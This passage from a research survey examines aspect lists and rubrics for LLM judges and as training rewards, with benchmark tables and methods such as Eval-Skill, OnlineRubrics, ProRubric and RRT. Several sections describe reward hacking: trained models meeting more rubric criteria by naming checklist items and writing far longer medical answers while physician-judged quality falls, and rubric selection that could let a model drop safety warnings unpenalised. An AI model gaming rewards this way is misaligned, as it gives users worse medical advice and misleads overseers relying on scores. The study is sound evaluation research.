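| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 67.6 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.2 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
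| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 56.7 |

The list lowered the average for four of the five judges. It helped most of them on precise instructions, as generated lists did in OpenRubrics, but hurt all of them on safety. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loss came from safety, and the model's average over the other four categories fell by less than a point. DeepSeek's average rose slightly, but only because the categories are weighted equally. The test has about 60 prompts on precise instructions and about 350 on safety, so if every prompt counted equally, DeepSeek would lose almost 3 points.

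A list written from the request alone may describe only what the user wants. For the padlock question, it would probably include workable steps and the right tools, and a refusal would fail on both. This could explain the safety results, though the experiment doesn't test it.

The same study's results help separate the effects of Rubric-RM's trained generator and its trained judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, replacing its own lists with the trained generator's raised accuracy from 50.6% to 51.3%. Replacing Qwen3-8B with the trained judge raised it to 54.4%, and removing the list raised it again to 55.9%. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt for all models, which may have put Rubric-RM at a disadvantage. Even so, training the judge seems to have helped more than training the generator.

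### What was wrong with the lists

To find out why the lists failed, Yue and colleagues took 200 wrong choices from each category that Qwen3-8B had made using its own lists. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted them using RIFT, a classification of rubric failures. The definitions below follow *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), and the examples are invented for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
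|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | The list omits a checkable requirement that the prompt implies | Nothing about bleeding |
| Misaligned or rigid | A criterion has the wrong goal, a false assumption or a needlessly strict demand | "States a dose of ibuprofen" |
| Redundant | Several criteria assess the same requirement | "Is thorough" and "gives enough detail" |
| Low signal | Responses of clearly different quality get similar scores | Only "mentions the knee" and "uses full sentences" |
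| Hackable | A response can score well without being better | Only "names three organisations" and "uses headings" |
| Subjective | A criterion uses an evaluative word without explaining it | "Is suitably reassuring" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements | "Warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol" |

Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the failures and misaligned or rigid ones for 24.1%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) divides RIFT into reliability problems, where repeated evaluations may give different results, and content validity problems, where the list doesn't measure what it should. Missing criteria and misaligned or rigid ones are both content problems, so clearer wording alone wouldn't fix them.

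Yue and colleagues added a category for errors that the list didn't cause. Many errors in maths and precise instructions fell into it, because the list included verifying the answer but the judge did this badly. A longer list wouldn't help with these misapplied aspects. For requirements that code can check, researchers have tested ARJudge's programs as one possible fix.

The percentages probably overstate how much the lists lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 43% of the benchmark even without a list, so it would have made many of the same errors anyway. Almost any list also looks incomplete once the correct answer is known. A more informative sample would contain only prompts that the judge got right without a list and wrong with one.

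### Guidance learned from earlier cases

One simple reply to a bad list is to tell the judge not to trust it too much. Yue and colleagues tried describing the list as merely an AI-generated reference, among other wordings, but the judge still followed misleading criteria. Their main proposal, Eval-Skill, replaces the generated list with written guidance for a whole category of prompts, learned in advance from 100 labelled cases. It works as follows:

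1. The judge decides the 100 cases several times. A stronger model reads small batches of these attempts with the correct answers and writes instructions for judging.
2. Using these instructions as references, the stronger model writes five different workflows, such as checking facts before style. Eval-Skill keeps the two that give the highest accuracy on the 100 cases and adds a combination of them.
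3. The judge repeats the cases with each workflow, and the stronger model adds principles for specific conditions.
4. Eval-Skill merges the principles in several ways and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the 100 cases.

The judge then reads the same guidance for every new prompt in that category. A simpler version, without the search through alternatives, already helped a good deal (accuracy on RewardBench 2 in percent):

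| Judge | No guidance | Simple guidance | Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 84.9 | 86.8 |

These gains may come from the labelled data behind the guidance rather than from making it in advance. Eval-Skill learns from 100 correct answers per category, while a judge writing its own list has none. On safety, DeepSeek rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, which suggests that it learned from the guidance when this benchmark rewards a refusal. CriterAlign's guidance had a similar effect on a holistic judge. A fair test of timing would give the same labelled cases to a model that writes a new list for each prompt.

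Unlike the generated lists, the guidance can specify what the judge should do first or when a rule applies. Its format may matter less than its content, though, since a version with only principles, many of them probably conditional, reached 69.8% with Qwen3-8B, close to the full method's 70.5%.

Learned guidance can also be wrong for a prompt. When Qwen3-8B judged answers to factual questions using guidance learned from a category that tests whether responses stay on topic, its accuracy fell from 52.2% to about 41%. On JudgeBench, where one set of guidance had to cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, neither Qwen3-4B nor Qwen3-8B improved. Yue and colleagues think these models had trouble following instructions with many branches.

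### Judges that return to the majority preference

A judge can have the right criterion and still not follow it. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,794 human judgments from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. It used creative and everyday requests, for which people often want different things. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them.

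For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that favoured response A and another that favoured response B. A judge then received one set at a time and had to pick the response that fitted it. In one test the criteria favoured the response the original user had chosen, and in the other they favoured the rejected response. A judge that followed the criteria perfectly would score 100% on both tests.

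The researchers also made the test with rejected responses harder. They added irrelevant criteria, or replaced some criteria with ones that favoured the other response, while keeping most of the original set so that the correct answer stayed the same. The table gives accuracy in percent on topics held back from training:

| Judge | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the rejected response | With irrelevant criteria added | With some criteria replaced |
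|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3 | 85.2 | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 | 73.0 | 67.9 |
| CRM-4B, trained on criteria | 97.0 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 93.5 |

All four general-purpose judges did worse when the criteria opposed the user's choice. Jia and colleagues conclude that these models learned the crowd's preferences in training, and that those preferences influence their verdicts even when the prompt gives a different standard. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote less convincing criteria for responses that really were worse.

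CRM-4B's results make that explanation less likely. This version of Qwen3-4B, trained to choose between two responses according to given criteria, did equally well in both tests. The criteria therefore contained enough information to identify the intended response, although the training may also have taught CRM-4B how GPT-4o tends to phrase them. A version trained to score each response separately averaged 71.1% over the topic tests, compared with 95.6% for the pairwise version.

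The high accuracies are weak evidence about ordinary judging, because GPT-4o wrote each set of criteria to favour a particular response. The differences between the columns are more useful. Irrelevant criteria alone lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 7 points, so unnecessary criteria can do harm even when the list still contains the right ones.

If the reference label is the majority's choice, a judge that ignores an aspect and picks the popular response will often be correct. This drift does the most harm when a developer deliberately chooses aspects that differ from popular taste.

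### What a claim-by-claim check misses

Splitting can also hide an omission. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this on a related task in which the judge grades one answer against a reference as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counts as partially supported. Zhang splits answers into factual claims, whereas the analytic rubrics that Chen and colleagues describe split quality into separately scored dimensions.

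The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need an answer for each interpretation, QAMPARI has questions with several correct answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. For every question, the judge graded an exact copy of the reference and a worse answer, for a total of 400 judgments per dataset. On ASQA and QAMPARI, the worse answer contained half of the benchmark's correct answers to the question. On TruthfulQA, it was a false statement.

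Zhang gave each judge the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, and varied what it had to split. One prompt told the judge to list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference. Another told it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covered them. The holistic prompt told it not to list claims, but to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style. The table gives accuracy on ASQA in percent:

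| Judge | Split the answer, all | Holistic, all | Split the reference, all | Split the answer, half answers | Holistic, half answers | Split the reference, half answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not tested | 43.0 | 62.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 |

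Splitting the answer lowered accuracy by 7.25 to 15.5 points compared with the holistic prompt, mostly because judges accepted half answers as fully supported. It also lowered accuracy on QAMPARI, by 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the gain was significant for two of the four judges.

One published example asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, while the answer gives only the first date. If $K(y)$ is the set of claims in the answer and $K(r)$ the set in the reference, the two directions of checking correspond to two different measures:

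$$\text{precision} = \frac{|K(y) \cap K(r)|}{|K(y)|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|K(y) \cap K(r)|}{|K(r)|}$$

The answer's one claim is correct, so precision is 1/1. It covers one of the reference's two claims, so coverage is 1/2. Opus 4.6 called the answer supported when it split the answer into claims, and partially supported with each of the other two prompts. A list of the answer's claims doesn't include the missing date, but it would include a false claim, which fits the better results on TruthfulQA.

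Zhang presents this mechanism as a hypothesis, but smaller tests support it. Asking Opus 4.6 for completeness didn't help when it split the answer. Its accuracy on 50 ASQA judgments stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. Another test kept the holistic instructions but replaced the judge's usual form, which has a field for "unsupported or missing points", with one that had fields only for the answer's claims. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, close to the results for splitting the answer. The judge may need somewhere to write down omissions before it takes them into account.

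Splitting the reference is the most successful fix for this failure. It beat the holistic prompt by 12.5 to 21.25 points on ASQA, using 28% to 29% more text. Splitting both the answer and the reference used far more text and did worse than splitting the reference alone, so adding the useful list from the reference doesn't restore all the accuracy lost to the misleading list from the answer.

These results depend heavily on counting half answers as incomplete. When Zhang labelled 60 of the cases, nine supposedly partial ASQA answers seemed fully supported. For example, one answer gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, as the question asked, but omitted when Congress passed it. Under these labels, splitting the answer got 54 or 55 cases right, the holistic prompt 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. The differences are small and come from one person's labels,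 but they show that a judge can be too strict about completeness.

Most preference judgments have no reference answer to split, but a pairwise judge can notice an omission in one response because the other response includes the missing point. In a small test with 25 ASQA pairs, holistic pairwise judges almost always picked the fuller answer. The test was easy because the fuller answer was always an exact copy of the reference, but the result is still a reason to let the judge compare both responses as wholes before the verdict, as CriterAlign does.

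### Whether reasoning judges still need aspects

A model that reasons at length before answering may work out for itself what to compare, which would make a supplied list unnecessary. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two kinds of help on RewardBench. They used small Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The results for the 4B model, in percent, were as follows:

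| Category | Neither | Rubric, no reasoning | Reasoning, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning tasks | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

On average, the rubric raised accuracy by about 5 points and reasoning raised it by about 10.5. Reasoning required more computation than the rubric, but less than showing the judge several worked examples. The exception was safety, where the rubric also beat reasoning with the 1.7B model, by almost 13 points. The safety rubrics define what counts as a proper refusal and when a refusal is excessive, and a model can't derive that policy by reasoning about the two responses.

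Jayarao and colleagues report no results for a judge that has both reasoning and a rubric, so their comparison can't show whether a reasoning judge would gain from one. Yue and colleagues did test the combination with generated lists, using Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 (average accuracy in percent):

| Qwen3-8B | No list | Its own list | List from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 57.0 | 50.6 | 57.0 |
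| With reasoning | 67.6 | 60.6 | 62.5 |

The judge's own aspect lists lowered its accuracy about as much with reasoning as without. DeepSeek's lists made no difference to accuracy without reasoning but lowered it by 5 points with reasoning. One explanation is that reasoning had already led the judge to better criteria than those on the list.

Criteria may still help a reasoning judge if they contain information that the judge can't work out itself. Yue and colleagues report that Eval-Skill, which draws its guidance from labelled cases, also improved Qwen3-8B with reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), rubrics from a stronger judge improved judges that don't reason, especially one without further training. That test doesn't show whether a reasoning judge would benefit too.

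Evidence from 2026 models is incomplete. Generated lists lowered the average for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and barely changed it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but both judged with reasoning switched off. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 lost less than the older GPT-4.1 when they split answers into claims, but Zhang made no matched comparison with and without reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their separate calls at high reasoning effort with all three language models, but they gave every judge criteria in every run. The missing experiment would have a current reasoning model judge the same pairs with no list, with a generated list and with a list learned from labelled cases.

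## Aspect lists used as a training signal

Training a model on aspect scores shifts its responses toward those that score higher, so the judge has to assess responses that the aspect list helped to produce. A list that works for choosing the better of two existing responses can fail on these new ones. Tests of compositional preference models showed that best-of-n selection already favours responses that a judge overrates. Training goes further because it makes the model produce more of them.

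The experiments below mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight. The judge gives each response $j$ a reward $R_j$, and training makes the response more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A criterion affects the advantages only if its verdict differs between responses in the group. If all eight responses meet it, it adds the same amount to every weighted sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group.

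The criteria that still produce different scores can be misleading. Suppose a list for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen gives one point each for warning about bleeding, naming a safer painkiller and telling the user to ask a pharmacist. In ordinary responses, the last two are good signs, because a writer who recommends another painkiller has usually noticed the interaction. But a model in training can learn to mention paracetamol and a pharmacist in every answer about pain. It then earns two of the three points even when its answer ignores the interaction, so those points no longer separate safe answers from dangerous ones.

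### When the developer makes the list

A developer can use one fixed list for the whole task, write a list for each prompt and freeze it before training, or revise the lists as the model changes. Several papers call the frozen per-prompt lists "offline", although each list covers only one prompt.

Writing an aspect list for each prompt takes less compute per judgment in training than in a single pairwise comparison, because the judge reuses the list. With eight responses per prompt and three passes through the data, the judge uses each list 24 times.

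### One list for the task or one for each prompt

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed aspect list with a separate list for each case in *ActReview*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to review research papers. Given a paper and a type of weakness, the model states what is wrong and then suggests a revision. They first trained it to imitate example reviews, then trained it further using GRPO with one of three rewards: a direct score from a judge, a score on one list for the whole task, or a score on a list for each case.

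To write a list for one case, GPT-5.4 read several of the model's own attempts, a reference written by a person and another written by GPT-5.4. The list combined weighted requirements with hard constraints, and a response that broke a hard constraint got no reward. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores for the trained models, with the average of the four scores in the last column:

| Reward | Claims, technical accuracy | Claims, overall | Suggestions, usefulness for revision | Suggestions, overall | Average |
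|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| One list for the task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Direct score from a judge | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| A list for each case | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 | 72.2 |

Training on the fixed list made the model slightly worse. A fixed list can't specify which experiment or passage matters in a particular paper, so the model may score well with comments that would suit almost any paper.

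Besides their timing, the lists for each case had the advantage that GPT-5.4 wrote them with access to reference answers and examples of the model's typical failures. A fairer test would give whoever writes the fixed list the same kind of material from a sample of papers. GPT-5.4 also gave the rewards for meaning and scored the results, so the last row may partly reflect its biases. Human annotators compared the final model with other systems on 200 cases but didn't compare the different rewards.

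Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, made their lists from the prompt alone. GPT-5 wrote weighted criteria, and another model wrote short programs for requirements that code can check, such as a word limit. Both stayed the same throughout training. For each response, the judge marks every criterion as met, partly met or not met, which gives a weighted average $s_r$ between 0 and 1. It also gives a separate holistic score $s_g$ on the same scale, and $s_c$ is the share of programs that the response passes. The reward is

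$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

or $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1 + \alpha)$ if the prompt has nothing for code to check. The weight $\alpha$ falls during training, so the holistic score counts for less towards the end.

Weng and colleagues used these signals both to rank existing responses and to train a 7B model, which makes it possible to compare the two uses. They also tested Skywork, a conventional reward model. In the table, the first column of figures is accuracy on RewardBench 2. The others are the trained model's scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, and on WritingBench:

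| Signal | Ranking existing responses | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Holistic score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| List | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| List and holistic score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| List, holistic score and programs | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The holistic score ranked existing responses better than the list did, but training on it produced a model that wrote less well. Skywork ranked them better than either, yet training on it slightly lowered the IFEval score. How accurately a signal ranks existing responses therefore does not reliably predict how well it works in training. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, since RewardBench 2 includes maths and safety while the training prompts mostly concerned instructions and writing. WritingBench also scores each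 response on criteria specific to the request, which could favour a model trained on lists of such criteria.

In both studies, using an aspect list for each prompt gave a better reward than using a holistic score alone. Weng and colleagues didn't include a fixed list for the whole task in this comparison, so only the *ActReview* experiment gives direct evidence on whether to use a fixed list or one for each prompt.

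### OnlineRubrics revises the list during training

Even a good list for one prompt can miss habits that the model develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the list rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant chemistry, and it gets nothing extra for adding a useful remark.

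Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a list that people wrote for each prompt, with about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert science prompts. At every training step, it does the following:

1. The current model writes eight responses to the prompt. A comparison model, which is either the original model or the one from the previous step, writes another eight.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the responses in pairs, one from each model, together with the existing list. It looks for differences that the list doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Each new criterion has to come from one of the two responses.
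3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1 mini checks the current model's responses against the old and new criteria. The reward is the weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive weight.
5. Training updates the model. In the published algorithm, the next step starts again from the human list and extracts new criteria from new responses.

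The argument for adding criteria treats the true reward as a weighted sum in which the list covers only some of the terms. If $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce, $g_R$ the update from the list and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]} \; \|w_I\|_1$$

The bound has two factors: the square root, which depends on how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the total size of the missing weights. Moving a criterion from the missing part to the list therefore lowers the bound, but only if the criterion belongs to the true reward. In the carbon dioxide example, a criterion based on the supposedly useful remark would reward the false statement that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

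Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with OnlineRubrics and with the human lists alone. The last column gives the better OnlineRubrics result minus the result with the unchanged human lists, in points:

| Measure | Before training | Human lists, unchanged | OnlineRubrics, original model | OnlineRubrics, previous step | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts, score on human lists | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 2.2 |
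| General prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 6.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 8.6 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 3.5 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Expert prompts, score on human lists | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 2.3 |
| Expert prompts, win rate | 31.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 1.9 |
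| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 0.6 |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 8%" refers to percentage points on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses to general requests. Such judges tend to prefer longer responses, so AlpacaEval also has a win rate adjusted for length. The adjustment reduces the gain from 8.6 points to 2.4 for the same version of OnlineRubrics. Training on the unchanged lists raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but didn't raise the adjusted one, so the model may have gained mainly by writing longer responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the improvement amounts to about four questions.

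These results don't establish that the gains come from revision itself, because OnlineRubrics also uses a longer list. One control, in which o3-mini extracted extra criteria from single responses, reached 48.1% on AlpacaEval and did worse than the unchanged lists on Arena-Hard and both reasoning benchmarks. However, those single responses came from the original model, so the control differs from OnlineRubrics both in making no comparison and in using no responses from the current model. A clearer test would extract criteria from pairs of responses once, before training, and then freeze them.

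### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how far a model can exploit a frozen list. While Qwen3-4B's score on the separate physician criteria fell by more than half, its score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual conversation went up. The researchers checked the result with several judges:

| Judge | Individual criteria, before | Individual criteria, after | Physician criteria, before | Physician criteria, after |
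|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not reported | not reported | 33.7 | 14.4 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the model that produced the training rewards. Doubao-lite's scores showed the largest improvement and the smallest loss, so a developer who evaluates a model with a judge from the same family as its training judge may underestimate the damage.

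No clinicians scored these answers. On a separate set with physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without any criteria. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66%, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 94%.

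A test on 300 medical cases helps explain what happened. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
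| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer that drops its main advice and mentions one more checklist item would therefore score higher. After training, the model wrote about four times as much. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them required that a long text not bury the referral to a doctor.

In a repeat of the training, the physician score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The effect of training also depended on the task. On four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

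The researchers argue that length didn't cause the drop in the physician score. When they halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but the score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the score, but only at strengths that also stopped most of the learning. The penalized models that scored 48 or higher all wrote fewer than 5,000 characters. Length may matter more than the first test suggests, even if the weighted sum encourages the longer answers.

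### What regrouping the criteria achieved

Under a weighted sum, a small increase in the probability of meeting a criterion always pays the same, whatever else the response gets wrong. The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, makes the payment depend on related criteria through the all-or-nothing groups described earlier. Before training, a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. If the criteria are independent and the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward from group $k$ is

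$$\frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{i \in k} p_i$$

where $W_k$ is the group's weight and $W$ the total. As an invented example, suppose a group has two easy criteria that the model meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. A small improvement on the hard criterion now pays in proportion to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the same improvement on an easy one in proportion to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The hard criterion pays 4.5 times as much, whereas with a sum and equal weights they would pay the same.

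A model rewrites each group of aspects as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". If a response does what the clause describes, it loses the credit for the whole group.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, ProRubric raised the physician score from 26.0 to 36.8 for the 4B model and from 29.5 to 45.8 for an 8B model. The 4B model's score on individual criteria also rose, from 32.1 to 35.0. But both models' physician scores remained well below their levels before training, 54.1 and 62.5. Points from different groups still add up, so the model can still gain points by adding material, and the 4B model's answers averaged 9,800 characters. In comparisons without criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's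 answers in 80% of decided pairs.

Simpler changes helped almost as much in medicine. A single overall score based on the unchanged list reached 36.7. Another change added one fixed criterion to every list, asking whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. This criterion raised the weighted sum's result to 34.2, and reached 43.1 when combined with ProRubric. The researchers exclude it from their method because it resembles what the physician criteria check. These results suggest that lists for individual prompts can benefit from a few criteria that apply to the whole task.

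### Choosing which criteria to judge

Checking every criterion for every response takes many judge calls. Yazdani and colleagues reduce their number with Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which adapts a method for designing exams. An exam question that every student answers correctly reveals nothing about who is better, and neither does one that nobody can answer. RRT treats criteria in the same way and assumes that they all reflect a single underlying quality $z$. The probability that a response meets criterion $j$ is

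$$P_j(z) = \Phi\left(a_j(z - b_j)\right)$$

Here $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the criterion's text. RRT then finds the value of $z$ that best explains a response's verdicts, assuming beforehand that most values lie near zero, and uses it as the reward. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards.

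The same model gives the expected information from judging a criterion, known as its Fisher information:

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2 \, \frac{\phi(u)^2}{P_j(1 - P_j)}, \qquad u = a_j(z - b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With $a_j = 1$, a criterion that a response has a 50% chance of meeting has a value of 0.64, and one with a 98% chance has a value of about 0.12. RRT adds up the information over all eight responses, has the judge check the criterion with the highest total, updates its estimate of each response's quality and chooses again. It stops when it reaches a set number of criteria.

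To measure the saving, Yazdani and colleagues looked for the smallest number of criteria that gave advantages with a 95% correlation to those from the full list. On average over four datasets, RRT could skip 21% of the criteria, compared with 10% when it chose which to skip at random. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B with different shares of the criteria. The table gives the average percentage of available points its responses earned after training. The base model earned 70.0%.

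| Reward | Criteria judged | Selection | Points earned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | Half | Random | 71.4 |
| RRT | All | | 75.2 |
| RRT | 80% | By information | 74.9 |
| RRT | Half | By information | 73.9 |
| RRT | Half | Random | 73.2 |

With half the criteria, RRT matched a weighted sum that used all of them, but scored 1.3 points lower than RRT with all of them. Judge requests fell by 49% on the medical and science data, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time. Choosing criteria by information scored only 0.7 points higher than choosing them at random, and this difference could be chance because each result comes from a single training run. Most of RRT's advantage over the weighted sum at half the criteria came from how it calculates the reward. That advantage may not extend to other models, since RRT and the weighted sum were about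 equal on Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.1 8B when all criteria were judged.

RRT can also update its difficulty estimates during training without changing the list's text. This added only 0.3 points to the 75.2% in the table.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that a model can meet more criteria and still give worse answers, which is a weakness of the outcome measure. Models trained with RRT wrote shorter responses than those trained on the weighted sum, which is a reassuring sign. The assumption of a single quality is harder to defend when aspects conflict. For the padlock question, a response with more workable steps may be more helpful but less harmless, so no single value of $z$ can describe it well. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model with several qualities could handle lists with conflicting aspects.

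Selecting criteria by expected information can also leave safety criteria unchecked. If nearly every response warns about bleeding, RRT assigns little expected information to checking for that warning and may skip it. A model in training could then start to omit the warning without losing any reward. Updated estimates might reveal the change, but the selection experiments kept the network frozen, and the judge produces no new verdicts to learn from when it skips a criterion.
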